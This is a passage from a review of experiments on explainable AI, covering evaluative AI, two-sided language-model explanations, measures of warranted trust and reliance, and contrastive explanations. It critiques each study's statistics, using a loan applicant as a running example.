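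Ignoring dependence can also hide evidence. The address on an application and the address in the bank's records may each have a weight of about 0, while a mismatch between them is strong evidence of fraud. A display with a separate bar for each fact cannot show this unless the designer adds the mismatch as a separate fact.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 Miller proposed a way of using such evidence, which he calls evaluative AI. Most decision aids recommend an option and then give reasons for it. Miller argues that people then fixate on that option and accept or reject it without seriously considering others. He proposes instead that the system point out the most likely options, let the user choose which to examine, and then give the evidence for and against each one, without necessarily recommending any. He intends this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes,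 where the extra effort is worthwhile. It would suit the loan officer better than Ana, who has already received a decision and needs to know the reason for it.

*Towards the new XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on house prices. Its 302 participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses and divided 100 points among a low, medium and high price according to how likely they thought each was. A model calculated the weight of each fact for each price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw no prediction but could look at the evidence about all three prices. By design, the model's prediction was wrong for half the houses.

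| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence about the hidden prediction | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the likelihoods (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The group with evidence about all three prices made the best judgments and took no longer than the others. Its large drop in over-reliance seems to come from hiding the prediction, since the group that saw only the evidence about the hidden prediction had a drop of almost the same size. Adding evidence about the other two prices reduced how often people disagreed with the model when it was right, from 41% to 24%. Participants without that added evidence had to guess which price their evidence was about, and Le and colleagues suspect that many gave up and relied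 on the facts about the house.

The recommendation would have led to better choices if the model had been more accurate. If the model had been right about 90% of the houses and people had followed it at the rates in the table, participants who saw its prediction would have chosen the right price at least 74% of the time, compared with at most 73% for those given evidence about all three prices. People might well behave differently with a better model, but the calculation shows that the result depends heavily on using a model that was wrong half the time.

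Le and colleagues also asked a separate group of 95 people to explain their choices. On most questions, those shown evidence about all the prices referred to it more often than the other groups did, and several noticed when two prices had about equal support. But for one house, the display showed only favourable evidence for a medium price and strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Showing all the options makes it easier to notice that a model is uncertain, but may not reveal that it is confidently wrong, because all the evidence may point to the same wrong answer. Their model also assumed that the facts about a house were independent, although newer houses, for instance, probably tend to have better kitchens.

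Kornowicz (2024) found no such benefit in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. His 375 participants in Germany read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median. One group did this without AI help. Other groups saw the model's probability, the evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative AI group had to click a button to see each side of the evidence.

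The evaluative AI group had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for those who saw only the model's probability. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), so the study doesn't show that evaluative AI made judgments worse, but it gives no sign of an improvement either. The evaluative AI group also took about 10 seconds longer to judge each person than participants working alone did.

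| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments per participant | 12 | 4 |
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| How often the model was right | 50% | 75% |
| Evidence | Some on screen from the start | Hidden until the participant clicked |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |

Several of these differences could explain the disagreement. The model in Kornowicz's task was right three times out of four, so following its advice was a better strategy there than in Le and colleagues' task. With only two possible answers, evidence against one was also evidence for the other, so people had no third option to overlook. Each person also made only four judgments, which makes their average score unreliable, so a modest benefit would have been easy to miss.

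Kornowicz's participants who saw the evidence at once, without a recommendation, may be the closest match to Le and colleagues' successful group. They averaged 0.185, slightly better than the 0.201 of people who saw the evidence and the recommendation together. That difference could easily be chance, but it matches the direction of Le and colleagues' result. The clicking may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than the missing recommendation.

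Kornowicz concludes that participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, yet 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group (63%) opened both sides every time. The way people described their decisions supports his conclusion better. Those working alone mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the people they were judging, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. Participants in the other groups with AI also mentioned fewer facts than those working alone. This suggests that people can still leave part of the thinking to a system that gives them evidence without a recommendation.

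Neither trial tested the setting Miller had in mind, because both recruited members of the public and offered them small bonuses. Le and colleagues also had no group working without AI, so their results show which display worked best but not whether any display was better than no AI.

### Two-sided explanations from language models

A language model can write a case for or against almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reading such arguments helps people who can't check the answer themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, who each received eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1, and half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each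 answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

Participants were in five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw a one-sided explanation, which DeepSeek V3 wrote when told to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong. The third saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect. The fourth saw R1's reasoning trace, which is the text it generated before answering, and the fifth saw a summary of that trace.

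| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Said it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |

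The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017), after allowing for differences between people and problems. This evidence is moderate because the 95% interval runs from 1.11 to 2.70 and the result is one of 15 comparisons, so chance could have produced one like it. People with two-sided explanations accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

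As with the house prices, whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. At the rates in the table, two-sided explanations lead to more correct judgments only if the model is right less than about 64% of the time. Above that, one-sided explanations do better, because there are more right answers for users to reject by mistake. A user might still prefer two-sided explanations when accepting a wrong answer would be much worse than rejecting a right one, such as when the question is about the dose of a drug.

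Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47% with no explanation, 44% with one-sided explanations and 41% with two-sided ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4, so they seem to have given readers some useful information. People were as accurate overall with reasoning traces as with two-sided explanations.

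In the clearest result, the odds of calling an explanation helpful were 2.8 times as high for one-sided explanations as for two-sided ones (p < 0.001). Each person saw only one kind and was asked whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, without R1's reasoning, so they could only have shown how R1 reached its answer by coincidence. R1's own reasoning traces got the lowest rating. A developer who chose a form of explanation by asking users whether it helped would probably choose the one that led users to accept the most wrong answers.

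Two-sided explanations may suit some readers better than others. Among people who said they might be able to solve a problem with more time, 64% of judgments were correct with a two-sided explanation and 47% with none. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 62% were correct with a two-sided explanation and 80% with none. These subgroups are small, and people chose their own category, but invented objections could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct judgment.

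Such objections can be weak. In one example from the study, R1 correctly solved an integral using a shortcut that works because the function is symmetric. The objections were that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, make a mistake in a later step or forget a factor of one half. None of these identifies a mistake in R1's answer, and a model could write much the same list about a wrong answer. If an objection is equally likely to appear whether the answer is right or wrong, its weight of evidence is 0. In Ana's case, "Credit records sometimes contain errors" is an objection of this kind. "The bank's statement shows that this payment arrived on time" is real evidence against the refusal, because such a statement would be much less likely if the credit record were correct.

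In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 online workers check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search system. The explanations were faster to use and led to similar accuracy overall, but people relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but did not significantly outperform showing them the retrieved passages. The participants in Palod and colleagues' study had no sources to consult, whereas Ana's loan officer can look up the payment. Two-sided explanations may be most useful when people have no such source.

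## Measuring whether belief, trust and reliance are warranted

An explanation can increase people's belief, trust and reliance without making any of them more warranted. Belief in an output is warranted to the extent that the evidence supports the output, and trust in a system to the extent that the system is dependable at the task. Reliance is warranted when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. If the lender adds explanations to its model's recommendations and its loan officers report trusting the model more, that is an improvement only if the model is dependable enough to justify the extra trust.

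### More acceptance, fewer correct decisions

The lender could run a trial on old loans whose outcomes it knows but its officers don't. In a hypothetical example, the officers review 100 loans with only the model's recommendation to approve or refuse, then a similar 100 with explanations as well. In each set, 80 recommendations are right, meaning the model recommends approving a borrower who repaid or refusing one who defaulted. With only two options, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

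| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All recommendations accepted (of 100) | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| **Correct decisions (of 100)** | 72 + 12 = **84** | 76 + 6 = **82** |

Acceptance rises from 80 to 90, but correct decisions fall from 84 to 82. Under-reliance halves, as the officers reject 5% of the right recommendations instead of 10%, but over-reliance grows, as they accept 70% of the wrong ones instead of 40%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations measures how well the officers tell them apart. It shrinks from 50 percentage points (90% against 40%) to 25 (95% against 70%).

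The number of correct decisions also depends on how often the model is right. At these rates, explanations add 5 correct decisions for every 100 right recommendations and remove 30 for every 100 wrong ones, so they would help overall if the model were right more than about 86% of the time. This count also gives every mistake the same weight, although approving a borrower who defaults may cost the lender far more than refusing one who would have repaid.

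### What each instrument can miss

Questionnaires are easy to administer, and researchers use them often. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Goodness covers qualities such as clarity and precision, which researchers who did not build the system judge with a checklist. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. In a test of the satisfaction scale, eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance in so small a group. But the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Readers may not give low ratings to a false explanation that is fluent and well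 organized.

One item on the scale is the statement that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the system and when not to. The loan officers in the invented trial could sincerely agree with it, even though the explanations made them worse at making that judgment.

Trust questionnaires can also mislead by combining trust and distrust into a single score. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire that AI researchers use most, which dates from 2000, on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. Its designers meant it to measure one quality, but the answers fitted two better, trust and distrust. An officer may think the model is usually right and still be wary of it, and a single score would make this officer look indifferent. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which scored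 the two separately, the correlation between them was −0.6. People who trusted more generally distrusted less, but the two scores were far from exact opposites.

To measure belief, researchers can ask people how probable something is before and after they read an explanation. Sometimes the correct size of the change is known. Based on the lender's records, one missed payment should lower the estimated chance of repayment from 60% to 45%. If an officer goes from 60% to 20%, a study that recorded only the direction of the change would count this as a success, even though the change, measured in log-odds, is almost three times as large as it should be.

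Researchers can also score the stated probabilities against what happened. The Brier score for one judgment is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 or 0. This score can improve even if people get no better at recognizing which recommendations are wrong. Suppose the officers start out 60% sure of every recommendation, and the explanations make them 80% sure of every recommendation. Since the model is right 80% of the time, their average score improves from 0.20 to 0.16. Telling them that the model is right 80% of the time might have improved the score just as much.

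Counting how often people agree with a system can overstate their reliance on it, because they may have already reached the same answer. Researchers can instead ask people to answer before and after seeing the system's output, and count how often they switch to right answers and to wrong ones. But committing to a first answer may change how people treat the output.

In a prediction task, users predict what the system will do next, which tests their mental model of it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking how confident they are and why they expect that result. A test that includes only refused applicants can't reveal the mistaken belief that a missed payment rules everyone out. Even perfect predictions don't show that reliance is warranted, because an officer could predict every recommendation and still accept all 20 wrong ones.

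Different tests of understanding can also give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well but misunderstood how it worked. They advise using more than one method.

### Explanations and trust in general

Explanations tend to raise trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of clinicians, and of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found a rise. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found an improvement and two found harm. None of the 20 studies in another review, *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or whether the explanations changed their decisions. In *Effects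 of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 107 experiments and concluded that research on how explanations affect perceptions, behaviour and real-world results remains fragmented.

Some of the rise in trust may have little to do with an explanation's content. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some users of a nutrition recommender explanations that contained no information, and these seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones. The study had only 30 participants, but it suggests that a trial meant to show that content matters should include an empty explanation.

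A larger and more recent experiment, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), tested whether text from a language model helps people understand the charts that explainable-AI software produces. The 128 participants saw charts for seven scenarios, including credit risk and heart attacks, once without text and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, participants' average agreement that they understood how the model worked rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and an older language model had similar results.

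Participants rated a single statement for each outcome. They did not have to find an error, decide whether to follow a prediction or show that they understood anything. Nearly all of the rise in trust was statistically associated with the rise in self-rated understanding, but Truss and colleagues acknowledge that an illusion of understanding would produce the same pattern.

Trust may also have risen for a simpler reason. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy from the original studies where these were available. Participants in the circuit-board scenario therefore read that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. Anyone might reasonably trust a system more after reading that, and this was one of the two scenarios in which trust rose most. The comparison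 can't separate the effect of explaining the chart from the effect of reporting the improvement in accuracy.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust a virtual egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg. The suggested settings came from Bayesian optimisation, which looks for good settings by trying some, modelling the results and using the model to choose what to try next. Participants cooked three eggs with only the suggested settings, then three more with an explanation of which settings to change, presented as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%, and the average score on a 19-item trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2 out of 95. Trust did not differ significantly between the three formats (p = 0.26).

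Everyone cooked without an explanation first, so practice may account for part of both rises. Scores also rose on the trust questionnaire's questions about familiarity with similar systems and general willingness to trust automation. An explanation of one egg cooker can hardly have given people experience with others, so some of the change probably came from spending longer on the task or answering the same questions twice.

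The finding about format is also narrower than the title suggests. The experiment compared three formats designed to convey the same information in different layouts, whereas contrastive and statistical explanations give the user different information. The result is a reason not to spend long deciding whether to show Ana a chart or a sentence, but it doesn't show whether she needs a contrast or a frequency.

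### Skin lesions judged by lay people and physicians

People can trust a system more and yet be worse at judging when to rely on it. Van der Waa and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations seemed to persuade people to follow even incorrect advice. In the May 2026 study of false trust, the explanations that people rated most helpful were also the ones that most often led them to accept wrong answers. A much larger study, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, compared people with different levels of expertise. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians.

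The lay participants looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about 2 of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and all but one group also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. Participants' average accuracy was 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

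| What lay participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped users more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong. The written explanations had the largest effect in both cases, and when the AI was wrong they did more harm than the prediction alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). Xu and colleagues report that these explanations rarely included made-up signs of disease. More often, they cited genuine criteria for melanoma, such as asymmetry, that were only partly present or hard to see in the photograph, which a lay reader has little chance of noticing.

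The written explanations would have ranked first if the study had measured only overall accuracy. At the rates in the table, they would lead to more accurate judgments than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But most of the overall improvement came from recognizing harmless moles, and a missed melanoma is much worse for a patient than an unnecessary visit to the doctor.

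The physicians had a harder task: typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, out of hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. This rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

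Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors, because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since accuracy can't fall much when physicians get only about one case in nine right. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has relied on a wrong output, but accuracy stays the same. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer would test this more directly.

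The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Participants counted as deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. People who could not have diagnosed the cases the AI got wrong would also meet this definition, even if they ignored the AI. It is therefore unsurprising that deferential lay participants had been less accurate on their own (65.8% against 72.5%). On the physicians' task, a higher share of the 320 medical students than of the physicians were deferential. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but the comparison has the same weakness.

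Physicians seemed to defer more when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu as saying that written explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference". Among physicians who read these explanations, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. However, the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so this difference amounts to three or four people.

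The written explanations gave physicians a better sense of when they were right, a benefit that measuring accuracy alone would miss. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. For lay people, the written explanations made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

Other experiments have found that explanations improve experts' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Average balanced accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% in one part of the study and from 84.0% to 86.3% in the other. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

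Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how several formats of explanation from a language model affect physicians' diagnoses. Explanations that set out the reasoning step by step improved accuracy by 7.2% compared with no explanation (p = 0.040) and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses (p = 0.004). The list therefore did no better than no explanation. Unlike the three formats in the egg experiment, these differed in content, and the choice of format affected accuracy.

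### What an explanation leaves unsaid

People can understand everything an explanation says and still draw a false conclusion from it. In the interviews about credit-card limits, users assumed the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones. An earlier and larger study by some of the same researchers, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how common such mistakes are. Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the United Kingdom four explanations of a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from it. One statement was about something the explanation said, and the other was about something it left out, for which the correct answer was always "cannot infer".

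| Explanation | Right about what it said |
|---|---|
| Plot of how two inputs affect the prediction | 85% |
| Chart of each input's overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The whole model, as a formula or a tree | 50% |

When asked about what the explanations left out, participants did best with the counterfactual explanation, but only 39% were right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. They did worse with the other three explanations, including the two they understood best. Those who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly. Doing well on statements about what the explanations said did not predict doing well on statements about what they left out, so an ordinary comprehension quiz would have missed the problem.

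Some participants may have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like admitting defeat, so the results may overstate how many had drawn a false conclusion. The method is still easy to reuse. The lender could ask Ana questions to which the right answer is "cannot infer". After telling her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, it could ask whether the missed payment counted against her more than her debts did. After giving her the repayment rates, it could ask whether missing a payment makes people default.

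### Requirements for a test

A test of a contrastive or statistical explanation should meet at least four requirements:

- Some participants, chosen at random, see the output without an explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty.
- Some outputs are wrong, and the researchers report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately. Two wrong outputs per person, as in the skin-lesion study, can reveal an average effect but say little about any individual.
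- Researchers measure belief and reliance separately, by asking for a probability and then for a decision. A trust questionnaire can be added to these but can't replace them.
- For a contrastive explanation, participants state what output they expect before they see the real one, and researchers check whether the foil matches. Participants without explanations should answer the same question, in case answering it changes how people decide.

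## Effects of contrastive explanations in experiments

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Michael Winikoff, AAMAS 2026) compares contrastive explanations with full explanations and with no explanation. BDI agents are software agents that choose actions by working through a tree of goals and ways of achieving them. Winikoff's software explains an action by listing the goals, conditions and preferences that led to it.

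In his example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, which requires a staff card. A colleague called Ann has better free coffee in her office, but only when she is in. A shop sells good coffee at a high price. Ann is out, and the agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If a user asks why it fetched its own card, the software lists six factors:

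- The agent's goal is to get coffee from the kitchen.
- A staff card is available.
- The agent has its own card.
- Ann is not in her office.
- The agent's preferences rank kitchen coffee above shop coffee.
- They rank using its own card above borrowing one.

If the user instead asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than borrowing a colleague's, the explanation keeps only two factors, that the agent has its own card and that it prefers using that card to borrowing one. The agent would have gone to the kitchen with either card, so Ann's absence can't explain the choice between them. The software finds the point in the tree where the fact and the foil separate, and drops the factors behind earlier choices.

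How much this shortens the answer depends on the foil. If the user names going to the shop as the foil, the same rules keep all six factors, because that option branches off at the top of the tree. The answer usually shrinks more for complicated agents. When Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, the typical contrastive explanation grew little longer once the full explanation had more than ten factors.

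Winikoff ran an online survey to find out what people think of the shorter answers, and analysed 104 responses. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. For instance, when the robot mixed the batter by hand, the full explanation gave the robot's goals of making the mix and making pancakes, and said that it had no mixer. The contrastive explanation mentioned only the lack of a mixer.

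On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). The group given no explanations had medians of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and its trust did not differ significantly from either of the other groups'. In two of the six scenarios, people given no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing than people given a full one.

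The full explanations may therefore have lowered trust more than the contrastive ones raised it. The full explanations were awkward to read, and one began, "I have not collected the ingredients, I have not collected everything I need". In two scenarios where the drone was delivering supplies, the full explanation wrongly described its task as guiding a responder. Better-written full explanations might have done as well as the contrastive ones. The robot and the drone also behaved sensibly throughout, so the survey can't show whether either kind of explanation helps people notice a mistake.

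At the end, all participants compared the two explanations for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suggests that people may dislike a contrastive explanation when its foil is not the one they expected. In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was tossing it. The contrastive explanation was only that the robot had a spatula. The software had removed the fact that the first side was ready, because this applies equally to tossing, but someone who wonders why the robot flipped the pancake now rather than later needs to know it.

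His suggestion also fits the other scenario in which people preferred the full explanation. A drone with a low battery has agreed to guide a responder but flies towards a charging station. Most readers would probably wonder why it isn't guiding the responder. But the foil was charging the battery, so the contrastive explanation was that the drone had not yet reached the station, and it left out the low battery.

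A third scenario fits less well. The drone has collected supplies and hands them to a responder. The foil is flying to the depot, which few people would expect the drone to do at that point. Yet participants slightly preferred the contrastive explanation, which kept the obvious reasons, including that the drone had reached the responder and was holding the supplies. People may dislike explanations that leave out the obvious reason, whatever the foil is. Winikoff did not ask participants what they had expected, so we can't tell from his data whether this is right. Also, in four of the six scenarios, the contrastive explanation didn't name its foil, so readers had to guess the comparison.

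### Preferences

In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) recorded what people expected. In their first experiment, 83 participants played the director of a childcare centre or a sales representative for a telephone company. They read a few facts about a family or customer, guessed the outcome, and then saw an AI system's prediction with two explanations side by side. The basic explanation gave the conditions that had led to the prediction. The contrastive one gave the same conditions but also addressed an expectation that a reader might reasonably have had.

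For example, one family already had good childcare. Of children with good childcare, 54% go on the waiting list and 11% get a priority place, so a reader might expect this family's child to go on the waiting list. The contrastive explanation used those figures to state this expectation, then corrected it by adding that nearly all such children get priority if their parents have challenging jobs and the children's health is average.

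Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it helped them understand the AI's reasoning and made them willing to act on the prediction.

| Task, and whether the prediction matched the participant's guess | Understanding: contrastive | Understanding: basic | Willing to act: contrastive | Willing to act: basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare, matched | 3.61 | 3.20 | 3.64 | 3.41 |
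| Childcare, did not match | 3.61 | 2.66 | 3.40 | 2.87 |
| Telephone, matched | 3.45 | 3.35 | 3.14 | 3.17 |
| Telephone, did not match | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.83 |

The contrastive explanations had a larger advantage when the prediction did not match the participant's guess. In the childcare task, this was because surprised participants rated the basic explanation lower for understanding, while the contrastive explanation's rating stayed the same. In the telephone task, neither difference in understanding was statistically significant, and participants preferred the contrastive explanations overall only when the prediction had surprised them.

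This supports the idea that people value a contrast most when they expected something else, but the contrastive explanations were also about twice as long (an average of 60 words, compared with 29). Surprised people may want more information of any kind. Maruf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of an explanation's length from the effect of its type.

In their second experiment, 89 people played patients whose risk of heart disease an AI system had predicted, and chose follow-up questions from a menu. The question about which changes would lead to a different prediction ranked first among people who wanted to understand the prediction and among those who wanted to change it, and second among those who wanted to keep it. The IBM designers in the question-bank study had recalled users asking hardly any questions of this kind, but people seem to want the answer once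 they know they can ask.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of preferences, with data from 2022. In it, 698 US adults each read one of six scenarios and ranked six styles of explanation. Complete explanations, which gave all the causes, ranked first overall on every measure, including trust and usefulness. Contrastive styles did better in some scenarios. When a navigation app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. When a bank refused a loan, participants preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with a successful applicant.

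That result favours the contrastive answer Ana's lender drafted, but the participants' reasons are less encouraging. About a fifth of them referred to particular inputs they thought important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario, these were often income and employment, and one person wrote, "income matters." People apparently liked explanations that cited what they already believed important. If Ana assumes that lenders care mainly about income, she may prefer an explanation about income to one about the missed payment, even if the missed payment is what she needs to check.

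### Reported trust

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, July 2026) found that clinicians reported a larger rise in trust from feature attributions than from counterfactuals. In the study, 39 nurses and physicians saw five synthetic patients whom a model had rated as being at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, they saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule in random order, and rated how far they agreed that each had increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

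The averages were 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. After adjustment for other factors, the gap between attributions and counterfactuals was 0.17 (p = 0.007). Participants also rated each type in general at the end of the survey. Attributions again scored highest, by 0.24, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

The presentation may have favoured attributions. Brown and colleagues added to each attribution chart any input that appeared in the other two explanations, so the charts covered five to seven inputs while the counterfactuals covered three to five. The counterfactuals were also hard to use. One replaced a patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply over time with healthier values, which together would have moved the patient just out of the riskiest 5%. A nurse caring for a plainly ill patient may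 well wonder which signs are the most worrying, which an attribution shows directly, but she is unlikely to wonder why the model didn't rate the patient slightly lower.

The ratings are also self-reports, and the patients were all meant to be at high risk, so a clinician who trusted every prediction would have made no mistakes. Still, of the 18 clinicians who wanted to see several types of explanation together, 15 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attributions.

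### Understanding

*Let Me Explain What I Did or What I Would Have Done* (2024) describes an experiment with 762 people that compared contrastive "why not" explanations, comparative "why" explanations and no explanation. Explanations improved understanding. People given "why not" explanations had significantly higher factual understanding than those given "why" explanations, but found the explanations more complex. Whether the system referred to itself in its explanations had no effect on trust or understanding.

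An earlier study, *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), found a narrower benefit. In the first of its two experiments, 45 people without diabetes imagined having type 1 diabetes and used a system that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw contrastive rules, such as the temperature at which the advice would have changed. Another saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right. The third saw only the advice.

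After 18 practice cases, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new cases and named the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor than the other two groups, but not at predicting the advice. They also reported understanding the system better than people without explanations did. Across all participants, however, reported understanding did not correlate significantly with performance on either test. The people without explanations named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, so the advice may have been too intuitive to leave much room for improvement. Several participants said they wanted to know why a rule held.

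Complete explanations worked at least as well as contrastive ones in a study of AI systems that learn by trial and error. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), participants memorized how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up in one half and down in the other, and stays put if the way is blocked. Participants then saw a decision tree for another player and predicted that player's next move. A complete tree gave the player's move in every situation, while a contrastive tree gave it only where the player differed from Alice and otherwise indicated that the player did the same as her.

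Small trees had four or five end points and large ones nine or ten. The researchers tested every combination of sizes.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Right with complete | Right with contrastive | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference (p = 0.052) |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete (p = 0.004) |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete (p < 0.001) |
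| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference (p = 0.68) |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. People did comparatively well with the contrastive tree only when it was much shorter than the complete one, and even then they did not answer faster. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter tree. Of the 87 people who started, the results include only the 51 who passed the practice questions.

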